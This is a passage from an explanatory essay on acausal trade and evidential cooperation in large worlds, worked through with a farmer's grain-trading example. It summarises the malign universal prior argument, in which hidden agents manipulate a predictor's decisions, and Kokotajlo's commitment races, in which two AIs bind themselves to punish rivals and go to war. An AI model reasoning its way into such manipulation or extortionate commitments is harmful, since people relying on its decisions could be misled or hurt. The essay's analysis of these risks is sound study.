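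The details can also mislead her. The dog and the snow make the scenario easier to picture, but each makes it less probable. If a story has five independent details, each with a probability of one half, only one in 32 of the scenarios that fit its outline has all five. Ada should ask which details the trade needs. It doesn't need the dog, because Ivo′ could feed her just as well without one.

Ivo's story might still describe a real partner. If travellers have told such stories for generations, Ivo′ may have grown up with tales in which he is the hungry one. The probability that he thinks of Ada might then be 0.8, which would raise *d* to 0.64 and her expected return to 12.8, more than she gives up. Her return depends on whether people in the other scenario have heard a matching story, not on how well Ivo tells his.

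A trader who chooses by connection to actual history can be pressured in the same way. Mark can't change the will that Ada's father signed, but he can mention it at every family dinner until she thinks of the will before she thinks of the draw.

### Multiplying copies

Unlike farmers, programs can copy themselves. Suppose a program that wants triangles has a prior weight of 0.01 and a *d* of 0.5, and could do something worth 20 to Ada. Its expected return is 0.1. If it then becomes a thousand copies, and Ada gives each one the original's weight, together they have a weight of 10 and an apparent return of 100, far more than the 16 she expects from Ben′.

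This works only if the program predicts that Ada counts agents. If she counts what they can do for her, the program gains nothing, because its thousand copies share the resources that one program had. Each copy can provide a benefit of only 0.02, and the total return is still 0.1. If every candidate made a thousand copies, their relative weights would stay the same and they would all have wasted resources.

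Copies might also help an agent that wants to appear in other traders' samples. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant pointed out that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to examine a sample and act on its statistics, so a civilisation could accept what others give without giving itself. Another participant replied that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should also appear in about a million simulations. Each civilisation could then give only to those it sees giving to the ones they simulate. He left open whether civilisations could reach such an arrangement.

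### Influencing a universal prior

An agent could also simulate the trader instead of copying itself. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out an argument by Paul Christiano that agents could influence anyone who predicts the world with a universal prior. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The prior favours short programs and ignores how long they take to run, so a program that runs a whole universe from its beginning can have a high weight.
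2. Some short programs produce universes in which agents with goals evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify one.
3. To make a prediction, such a program also has to specify which part of its universe to read as output. Agents who understand this can take control of places that a short program would be likely to read.
4. There they write an accurate record of what someone in another universe observes, so the program predicts well and keeps its weight.
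5. When that person faces an important decision, they write whatever would lead her to decide as they wish.

If Ada used such a prior, her beliefs about what follows from feeding travellers could come partly from agents who want travellers fed.

These agents would have to predict what Ada observes, which of her decisions matter and which programming language her prior uses. Xu thinks they could concentrate on universes whose version of the prior favours them. He guesses that between one in a billion and one in a million universes fit this description, which would let the agents devote a million to a billion times as much predictive effort to each.

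Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, calls the target universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. He quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which Adversaria builds a trillion full-scale reconstructions of Predictoria. If the two universes have the same laws, pointing to one reconstruction takes about as many bits as pointing to the original. Each reconstruction therefore gets about the same weight as the original, and together they far outweigh it.

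Wyeth had rejected the argument before, and now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. But he lists many conditions that Adversaria would have to meet. It has to be simple and still evolve intelligent life, probably early on, because specifying a very late moment takes more bits. Its inhabitants have to care about other universes and have a lot of spare computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators (Xu suggests that a hundred rivals could each act with a probability of 1%). Whenever an important moment passes without interference, Predictoria has more reason to think that nobody is interfering. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

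The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No program can compute the universal prior, so strictly speaking, agents inside programs can't use it or simulate anyone who does. They would have to try to influence people who use approximations, and it is unclear whether the argument applies in that case.

As a defence, Xu also considers letting some precise detail of history determine which version of the prior to use. Manipulators would then need a computationally demanding simulation to find out which version it was. Ada could similarly base her choice on a detail that both she and Ben′ know, such as the names on the oldest gravestones. This would work better than throwing dice, because Ben′ has to predict her too, and dice would hide her choice from him as well as from a manipulator.

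Even without manipulators, considering all possible programs casts doubt on trades with distant agents. Examples of acausal trade usually start with agents picked because they would trade. Among all the programs that one could write in some simple language, those with real trading partners may be very rare, and programs that have made a modelling error and are "trading" with partners who don't exist may vastly outnumber them. Nobody knows the proportions. If Ada thinks nine in ten traders like her have made this error, and has no evidence that she is an exception, she should cut an expected return of 24 to 2.4.

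### Exaggerating what one wants

Agents might also merge their goals by agreeing to maximise a joint utility function. If that function simply adds up their utilities, an agent can gain by strengthening its preferences. Suppose some resources could produce either 10 units of utility for Ada or 6 for the triangle-maker. Maximising the sum would give the resources to Ada. But if the triangle-maker redesigns itself to value every triangle twice as much, its 6 units become 12, and all the resources go to triangles. An agent whose exaggerated preferences let it exploit the merger in this way is called a utility monster.

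The monster has to predict which formula its partners will use. Doubling all of an agent's utilities changes none of its own choices, so the larger numbers give partners no reason to favor it. Partners could rescale the utilities, or use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the agents' gains rather than the largest sum. Suppose Ada and the triangle-maker divide ten sacks, and the triangle-maker gets *x* of them. The product *x*(10 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 5. Doubling the triangle-maker's utility gives 2*x*(10 − *x*), which is also largest when *x* is 5.

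Other changes would still help a candidate. If the triangle-maker redesigns itself so that its first four sacks are worth nothing to it, the product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 7, so it gets two extra sacks. But if both sides redesign themselves so that their first six sacks are worthless to them, no division of ten gives each of them something it values, and the merger fails. Ada could insist on using the triangle-maker's preferences from before it expected to merge, if she could work out what they were.

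### Refusing to reward threats

A more basic weakness of Ada's formula is that it treats avoiding a harm like receiving a benefit. Suppose Rolf wants the sacks, and Rolf′ will burn down Ada′'s barn unless he predicts that Ada gives them to Rolf. The barn is worth 30 to Ada. With a weight of 1 and a *d* of 0.8, giving Rolf the sacks has an expected value of 24, the highest on her list.

Ada can avoid this by giving nothing to agents who do harm only to gain compliance. This policy applies to Rolf′, who has no other reason to burn the barn. Suppose he values Rolf's getting the sacks at 10 and burning the barn at −5. If he thinks Ada will comply with probability *p*, making the threat is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to him, which is positive only if *p* is above one third. Ada therefore doesn't have to be certain to refuse, but Rolf′ has to be able to predict that she will refuse with a probability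 of at least two thirds.

Even with this policy, she loses 1.5 on average if Rolf′ misjudges her and burns the barn one time in twenty. Giving in would lose her 10 every time and give others a reason to threaten her.

An evidential theorist who takes the threat as given would pay, because 24 is more than 10. An updateless agent would refuse if she saw that her policy affects whether Rolf′ makes the threat. If he would burn the barn whatever he predicted, neither paying nor refusing would protect it.

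Some agents have little to fear from Rolf′. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong points out that extortion works only if an agent's utility has a "negative side", meaning that someone with no causal connection to the agent can lower it. If an agent wants as many staples as possible and Rolf′'s world has none, the worst he can do is make none, which he would have done anyway. Such an agent might still accept a bad bargain, but it can't lose anything to a threat. Rolf′ can threaten Ada because she cares about Ada′, and that same concern makes her trade with Ben′ possible.

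### Telling a threat from an offer

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong defines extortion by comparing what he calls the default, where nobody makes a threat, with what happens if the victim surrenders or resists. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter but worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must leave both of them worse off than the default, and the extorter worse off than if he had let the matter drop. A trader who walks away from a negotiation is also making a kind of threat, but he leaves the other side at the default.

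People often disagree about what the default is. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was a world where countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey.

Philosophers who write about coercion call this default the baseline. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, Nozick thought a threat makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would be in the "normal and expected course of events". Kiener's *Coercion* discusses Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a man every morning, whatever the man does. One day the owner promises not to beat him the next morning if he performs a task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient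 prefers, so he concluded that it is a threat.

An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Frankfurt's objection that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer.

Ada needs a baseline for predicting how candidates respond to her policy. She could ask what each candidate would do if it expected her never to respond. Rolf′ would leave the barn alone, so his proposal is a threat, while Ben′ would probably keep his grain, which makes his an offer. If Ada were known to ignore all proposals, she would be protected from Rolf′ but lose the trade with Ben′.

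By this standard, the slave owner is making an offer if he would have gone on beating the man anyway. This doesn't excuse him, because the test identifies payments that encourage people to do harm, not who is in the right.

The test can also be hard to apply. Armstrong imagines a photographer who happens to catch an adulterous couple in a picture of someone else, then charges the couple to suppress it. The photographer may never have intended to blackmail anyone. But if photographers who avoid the places where lovers meet can't make a living, the others stay in business because couples pay. Similarly, Ada might find a class of agents who would do harm whatever she did, but who exist only because others have rewarded agents like them for stopping. To classify them, she would have to model how the class came to exist.

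Armstrong thinks that settling on some default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can then adjust their expectations. People who deal with one another often settle on a default through norms. Acausal traders can't negotiate a norm, so they would need a default that is a focal point for both sides.

### Racing to commit first

Rolf′ could try to defeat Ada's policy by binding himself to burn the barn even if he predicts she will refuse. If she learns of this before she settles her policy, she may decide to pay.

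In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences can all have a reason to commit as early as possible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash.

"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its own choices, not to clock time, which two unconnected scenarios might not share. Rolf′ is first if Ada works out his commitment before she has made hers. She might therefore weaken her position by thinking carefully about her candidates. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this problem worse, because agents who can predict one another's reasoning can't bluff and are under constant pressure to commit before they have thought enough.

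If both sides commit without knowing about each other, the result can be disastrous. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish bullies severely. One thinks demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet, they go to war.

The two solutions can differ a lot. Suppose Ada and a partner divide ten sacks that they value equally, but the partner can use only five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of the most it could get, which is about 6.7 for Ada and 3.3 for the partner. If each insists on the solution that favours it, they demand about 11.7 sacks in total.

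Researchers have not settled how to avoid such races. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) notes in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments could help AIs cooperate but could also lock in incompatible demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent shouldn't simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. The writer reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the solution might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into a disaster.

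Ada's policy is also a commitment, but it is milder than those of Kokotajlo's AIs because it only withholds grain. If she mistakes Ben′'s offer for a threat, she loses the 6 she would have gained from the trade. If she had bound herself to punish anyone she considered a bully, both of them could lose much more from the same mistake.

### The candidates who remain

If Ada refuses to reward threats, she removes Rolf′ from her list, along with everyone else who can offer only not to harm her. She also removes many of the opponents that people invent to cancel out a candidate, since most of them punish an act only to discourage it. But she keeps opponents who offer a reward for not acting. She also keeps any agent that offers to hold back from pursuing aims that conflict with hers, if it would have pursued them anyway.

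Armstrong points out that how easy the remaining candidates are to trade with depends partly on how they value things. An agent that wants as many well-fed travellers as possible gains from every meal they are given, wherever someone provides it. But if an agent cares about the average quality of some kind of object, extra copies made elsewhere might make things worse. Another agent might want a network in which every member knows every other member's name, and a second network in another universe would not benefit it.

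None of this rules out Ben′, S or Cora′, who all offer benefits and want something Ada can provide. She still has to choose among them by expected return.

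## Dealing with a whole population instead of one partner

Ada has been looking for the one candidate who offers the highest expected return. But if many agents reason as she does, her choice is evidence about all of them. Perhaps she should do something for the values of every agent who cooperates in this way, rather than pick one partner, and expect them to do something for hers.

Supporters call this evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Oesterheld (2017) developed it in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* under an earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality. He combines Hofstadter's superrationality with the hypothesis that the universe is large enough to contain many agents who think about such choices much as people do. Under that hypothesis the partners are real, so Ada needn't decide whether to deal with agents who never exist.

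### Evidence about many agents at once

Oesterheld starts from a game of Hofstadter's. Twenty players, who can't communicate, each choose between raising every other player's payoff by $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player gets $38 if they all cooperate, but only $5 if they all take the money.

When there are many other agents, cooperating can be worthwhile even if the connection with each of them is weak. With only one other player, cooperating could never pay, because a player would give up $5 to receive at most $2. With nineteen others, it pays if the dependence *d* between her choice and each of theirs exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13.

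In a more general calculation, *n* agents all decide alike. Each can produce a benefit *b*ᵤ for its own values, or a benefit *b*ₒ for each of *k* agents chosen at random. If everyone helps others, an agent has a *k*/*n* chance of being among the beneficiaries of each of the *n* helpers, so it expects

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒ = *k* *b*ₒ

Helping is better if *k* *b*ₒ > *b*ᵤ, regardless of the size of the population. If each agent can help only one other, it should do so whenever it can achieve more for that agent's values than for its own, so it gives its own values no priority.

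That conclusion assumes that the agents' choices are perfectly correlated and that everyone faces the same choice. For two agents whose choices are imperfectly correlated, Oesterheld divides *b*ᵤ by *d*, which gives the condition Ada has been using.

### Who belongs to the pool

Oesterheld sets five conditions for joining the partner pool, the set of agents a trader treats collectively as its partner. A member must care about what happens in the world, not only about its own acts or experiences, and its concern must extend to places where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out what it wants and have some power to provide it. Cooperation must also leave it better off.

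He illustrates the fourth condition with an invented species, the Namuhs, who reason well about acausal cooperation but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies couldn't exist under this universe's laws of physics. Nobody here can do anything for them, so their existence shouldn't affect what anyone here does.

A trader doesn't need to know any member's values exactly. If the values agents hold lie close together, a small mistake means she helps slightly different members from the ones she had in mind. But if they form tight clusters with empty space between them, a small mistake means she helps nobody. Oesterheld expects clusters on any one planet, but thinks a large enough multiverse would fill many of the gaps. If he is right, the pool has an advantage over a single partner, because a gift that slightly misses what Ben′ wants may still please someone else.

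The easiest values to serve are therefore popular ones that are simple enough to guess and compatible with many others. Oesterheld advises members to look for acts that benefit many value systems at once, and to give less priority to concerns that only they have. If equal numbers of members with equal resources want opposite things, they should leave the matter alone and spend those resources on something both sides want. For example, villagers and shipowners who disagree about a low bridge might both welcome a lighthouse.

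Members of the population don't have to be able to help the same agents who help them. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who can each either give the next player $5 or keep $2. Nobody can give to the first player, but a player who doesn't know her place in the line almost certainly has someone before her. That person is probably reasoning as she is, so she should give.

If the players know their places in the order, the first has no reason to give. The second can see this, so she has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to each later player. Oesterheld's remedy is for the players to be updateless.

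He would exclude only agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Every cooperator knows that this rule can't exclude them. If Ada looked for a narrower rule that suited her, that would be evidence that others were looking for such rules too, and some of those rules might exclude her.

A pool also helps uncommon agents. The canal-lovers, whom nobody chose as partners, would get some canals from the other members. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* adds that one agent may help a second, who helps a third, who helps the first, even if no two of them could have traded as a pair.

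### One set of weights for everybody

Members still have to decide how much to do for each set of values. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same compromise utility function. He requires that if every member likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise function ranks it at least as high. Any such function is equivalent to a weighted sum of the members' utility functions with no negative weights, by a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. The requirement is weak, since it even allows a member to give itself all the weight.

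The case for a common set of weights is that members who favour themselves miss opportunities for mutual gain. Suppose two members in symmetric situations can each take 10 units of utility or give the other 15. If each counts its own utility double, it compares 20 with 15 and takes the 10. If both use equal weights, both give, and each gets 15.

Treutlein proves a general version. If members' utilities add up across places and everyone gives those utilities the same positive weights, no change could benefit one member without harming another. If members can shift smoothly between serving different values and their weights differ, some change could always do so. The theorem requires members to agree on the weights but doesn't specify what the weights should be.

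Adding up utilities in this way lets each member do her part without knowing what the others are doing. Some values can't be added up like this, such as caring about average welfare across the multiverse. Or suppose a member wants somebody, somewhere, to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis. A second proof would add nothing, so the others would have to decide who should attempt it.

### Choosing the weights

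Utilities have no common unit, so the triangle-maker could gain under a simple sum by doubling its own utility function. One remedy is to rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave a member worse off than if she hadn't joined. For example, a millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes equal weight would spend half her resources on them and get little back.

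Another remedy is to scale each utility function by its variance, which measures how widely it ranges over the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives an example in which this goes wrong. The first player can give up 1 unit of utility to provide the second with 3. The second player can harm the first but cannot help it. Their utility functions have equal variance, so the sum of the scaled functions is highest when the first player makes the gift and ends up with −1 instead of 0.

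The example is a slightly unfair test of variance scaling, because the first player already has its best outcome and couldn't gain from any compromise. Treutlein's own bargaining model assumes that everyone can gain. But he is right that variance scaling includes no check that everyone does gain.

He prefers to start from what would happen without a compromise and pick an outcome that is better for everyone. That outcome then determines the weights. In his main example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. If one of them spends *x* units on Bob's values, Bob gains √(2*x*), so the first units help him most. Without a compromise, each spends everything on their own values.

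Under the Nash solution, each of them spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. For the same figures, each spends about 2.02 units on Bob's values under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

| Outcome | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash solution | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 10.96 | 4.02 |

If Alice followed the Nash solution while Bob followed the other, she would get about 11.13 and he would get about 3.93. Both would still do much better than with no compromise. The same two solutions led to war between Kokotajlo's AIs, but those AIs had committed to punishing anyone who demanded more, whereas Alice and Bob only help each other by slightly mismatched amounts.

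Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the better candidate for a focal point among agents who can't communicate. Several sets of plausible axioms lead to it, and so do several models of how people bargain. He also reports that Google Scholar searches consistently find more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, though he admits that Nash's fame may partly explain this. Paper counts on Earth are also weak evidence of what distant agents find obvious.

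His other objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution concerns members who want the same thing. Suppose three agents have a surplus of 1 unit to divide, and two of them have the same values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared values. The Nash solution maximises the product of all three agents' gains. If *x* is the amount that goes to the shared values, that product is *x* × *x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is two thirds. Treutlein thinks the Nash result is right, because two agents deserve two shares.

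But it also rewards the copying trick Ada encountered when she counted candidates one by one. If one of two members copies itself and the pool counts both copies, its values get two thirds of the surplus instead of half. To prevent this, the members would have to agree on what counts as one agent, or weight values by the resources behind them.

### When to fix the weights

The right weights may also depend on what the members already know. Oesterheld describes two agents who will share a cake machine. The first values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each can either send itself some cake or send the other agent 20% more. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which.

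Suppose each agent can either keep one cake or give the other 1.2 cakes, and the flavours are equally likely. If the agents adopt equal weights today, all the cake will go to whoever prefers the flavour. Each agent then has a 50% chance of getting 2.2 cakes worth 2 utility each, so its expected utility is 2.2. It would be 1.5 if each kept its own cake and 1.8 if each always gave cake to the other.

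If the machine then turns out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing, though it could have had 1 by keeping its own cake. It would now prefer new weights. Oesterheld concludes that members should settle on weights before they know whom the weights will favour. He doubts that this matters much in practice, because nobody knows enough about the whole multiverse for the weights to shift far.

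It could matter to Ada, who already knows that she has ten sacks and Cora has none. She may have to give more under weights that would have seemed fair to both families before the draw than under weights that give her a reason to join today.

### Members who expect different populations

Treutlein's next model, a Bayesian game, drops the assumption that agents know everything about each other, as Alice and Bob do. Each agent has a type, made up of its values and circumstances. The agents share a prior over types, but each updates on its own type, so their beliefs about the population may differ.

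When there are many agents, what one agent does for itself hardly affects the total benefit it gets. The agent should compare what agents of other types would do for it with what other agents of its own type would stop doing for their shared values.

In one of Treutlein's examples, two types are equally common. An agent can produce 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other, or 2 units for each. Agents of the same type always act alike. Suppose the two types' choices also match perfectly. Then:

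| Number of other agents | Expected utility if all cooperate | Expected utility if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

The agent gives up 1 unit in its own world by cooperating. Each of the other agents then gives it 2 units instead of an average of 1.5, so it breaks even with two others and gains with three or more. The same pair of actions can therefore be a bad trade between two agents and a good one in a larger population.

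If an agent thinks another agent has a probability *p* of belonging to the other type, it expects cooperation to add 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, for each agent. In this example, cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above one third, however large the population is. An agent that takes its own existence as evidence that its type is common will assign a lower *p*, so it may see little to gain.

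Treutlein also asks which patterns of behaviour could last among agents who treat their choices as evidence. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, which is a set of beliefs about how everyone's choices are correlated. Under these beliefs, nobody expects to do better by choosing differently, once they account for what a different choice would indicate about the others.

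He proves that any pattern of fixed actions qualifies if every type does at least as well as in an ordinary equilibrium, where each agent serves only itself. If every type gained from each of several ways of dividing its help, all of those ways would qualify, so the agents would still need something like a focal point to choose one.

The agents' beliefs about one another are also hard to determine. To estimate what distant agents do if she gives, Ada has to consider what they infer about her, which depends on the choice she is still making. Treutlein sees no sharp line here between ECL and trades based on mutual simulation. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this problem with his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. CLR did some of the research on the subject, but according to its *Overview*, the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

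### What happens without a compromise

Alice and Bob measured their gains from a default outcome in which each serves only their own values. In ordinary bargaining, the default is whatever happens if the talks fail. Members of a pool never hold talks, so they have to imagine what the default would be.

Serving one's own values is the natural default, but a member might imagine the others choosing their defaults to strengthen their bargaining positions. Treutlein calls the result the threat point. Bargaining from it can leave members worse off than if everyone had served their own values. He thinks coercion should be irrelevant when nobody makes an explicit threat, but the bargaining is imaginary too, so he doesn't rule it out. Ada's policy of not rewarding threats gives her a reason to reject the threat point, but she has to hope that the other members also reject it.

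Some members might also do better in a smaller group. Suppose two members can each give up 10 to provide benefits worth 20, while a third can provide nothing. If all three share the total of 40 equally, each contributor receives about 13.3, a net gain of about 3.3. If the two contributors leave the third out, each receives 20, a net gain of 10.

Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. The Nash solution sometimes fails this test. He shows that when utilities add up across places, a stable compromise always exists if any group that leaves expects the outsiders to choose, among the options that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group. If the outsiders would each go back to serving their own values, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two members can harm a third.

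This conflicts with Oesterheld's advice to include agents who can't repay. He would answer that contributors who exclude weaker agents have evidence that stronger agents are excluding them too. That is a good reason to include weaker agents for a civilisation that doesn't know how it compares with others. It is a much less persuasive reason for two contributors who know that nobody else has anything to offer them, unless they are updateless.

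### Norms instead of trades

A more ambitious proposal treats distant civilisations as a society with norms as well as trade. A civilisation would work out what a broad range of others would approve of and do that, so that many could respond at once. It could also help shape the norms, for example by refusing certain trades, as a country might impose an embargo.

Supporters expect many of these norms to concern boundaries. Just as people shouldn't enter a home without the owner's consent, a civilisation shouldn't visit another's planet without that civilisation's consent. They think moral philosophers have been looking for such norms all along, in a rough way.

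They also think that argument is a cheaper way to reach agreement than simulation. If A simulates B, who is simulating A, the simulations can nest without end. A proof can refer to other proofs without this problem. A result called Payor's lemma shows how. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm. Suppose the agents' ways of deciding guarantee that *x* is true if they can prove the conditional "if *x* is provable, then *x*". The argument has four steps:

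1. If *x* is true, the conditional is true as well.
2. So if *x* is provable, the conditional is provable.
3. By the guarantee, *x* then follows. This shows that if *x* is provable, then *x*, which is the conditional itself.
4. The agents have now proved the conditional, so by the guarantee, *x* is true.

The lemma shows how agents can rely on one another to follow a norm without simulating anybody, but it doesn't determine which norm they follow. The same four steps work for either "everyone feeds travellers" or "everyone helps their labourers", as long as the agents are disposed to follow that norm on those terms. Ada would still have to find out which norm distant agents had in mind.

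Critics ask why civilisations would settle on norms when each could work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. Supporters reply that merging is risky, partly because some agents might exaggerate their preferences. Before merging, civilisations would also have to agree on who may take part and whether to add or multiply utilities, which supporters regard as questions about boundaries.

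The reply shows that a merger needs some prior rules. But rules for merging utility functions could be very different from rules about consent and homes, and civilisations that agreed on them might merge after all.

It is also unclear whose approval matters. Much of this society might consist of AIs that other civilisations created by accident, with goals their makers never intended. Civilisations that expand aggressively would control more resources than peaceful ones, so they would have more to offer. They may also have little use for a norm against entering without consent. If humans can contribute almost nothing, a powerful civilisation might see no reason to ask for their consent. Oesterheld's line of players offers a partial answer, since even a powerful civilisation may not know whether a stronger one exists.

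Supporters accept that such norms don't enforce themselves. They point out that humans often treat one another badly, and they don't expect AIs to discover and obey the norms automatically.

### Dividing Ada's sacks

Suppose Ada, Ben′, S and Cora′ form a pool, and each divides its help equally among the other three. Ada gives a third of her grain to each of Ben, the travellers and Cora. Her joining is now evidence about all three candidates, so she can add their expected returns from her original table to get 16 + 6 + 5 = 27. But each of them gives her only a third of its help, so she expects 9 in return for grain worth 10.

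Under this rule, Ada gets the average of the three returns, and adding more members like these wouldn't raise it. If she trades with Ben′ alone, she gets the highest of the three. The pool can do better only if help is worth more when members spread it out. If each member could find an act that fully benefited two of the other three, Ada would expect two thirds of 27, which is 18.

Spreading also works better if the first part of any help is the most valuable. Suppose the value of help grows with the square root of the amount, so a third of the help is worth about 58% as much as all of it. Ada's expected return from the pool is then about 15.6, almost as much as the 16 from Ben′, and it relies less on any single estimate. If *d* for Ben′ is really 0.7 instead of 0.8, trading with him alone returns 14, while the pool returns about 14.4. If *d* for S is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the pool returns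 about 19.

Equal shares are only one possibility. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that, ideally, the compromise would reflect how values are distributed among all the cooperators. That points to weights based on *w*, the prior weight of each candidate's scenario. But Treutlein's discount for types that may not be correlated cooperators suggests multiplying *w* by *d*. With square-root returns, Ada achieves the highest weighted sum by dividing her grain in proportion to the squares of the weights:

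| Weights | Sacks for Ben | Sacks for travellers | Sacks for Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| *w* | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| *w* × *d* | 8.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Two reasonable sets of weights send most of the grain to different people, just as two ways of choosing a single partner did.

Multiplying by *d* also brings back the disagreement that common weights were meant to prevent, because Ada's estimates of *d* apply only to her and Ben′ has his own. The distant owners in S probably depend on one another much more than on Ada or Ben′. Treutlein's theorem implies that agents may waste opportunities if they all use personal weights, but with common weights Ada may have to help agents who hardly respond to her. Oesterheld leaves open how far cooperators would cluster with the agents they correlate with most strongly.

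Whether Ada should join the pool depends on what she would do otherwise. If she would keep her grain, joining with equal shares gains her about 5.6. If she would trade with Ben′ and gain 6, joining makes her slightly worse off, and she could reasonably ask for a larger share.

Ben′ has to make the same decision. If he prefers a pool that leaves Ada out, she can expect only about 6.4 from S and Cora′, so she should keep her grain.
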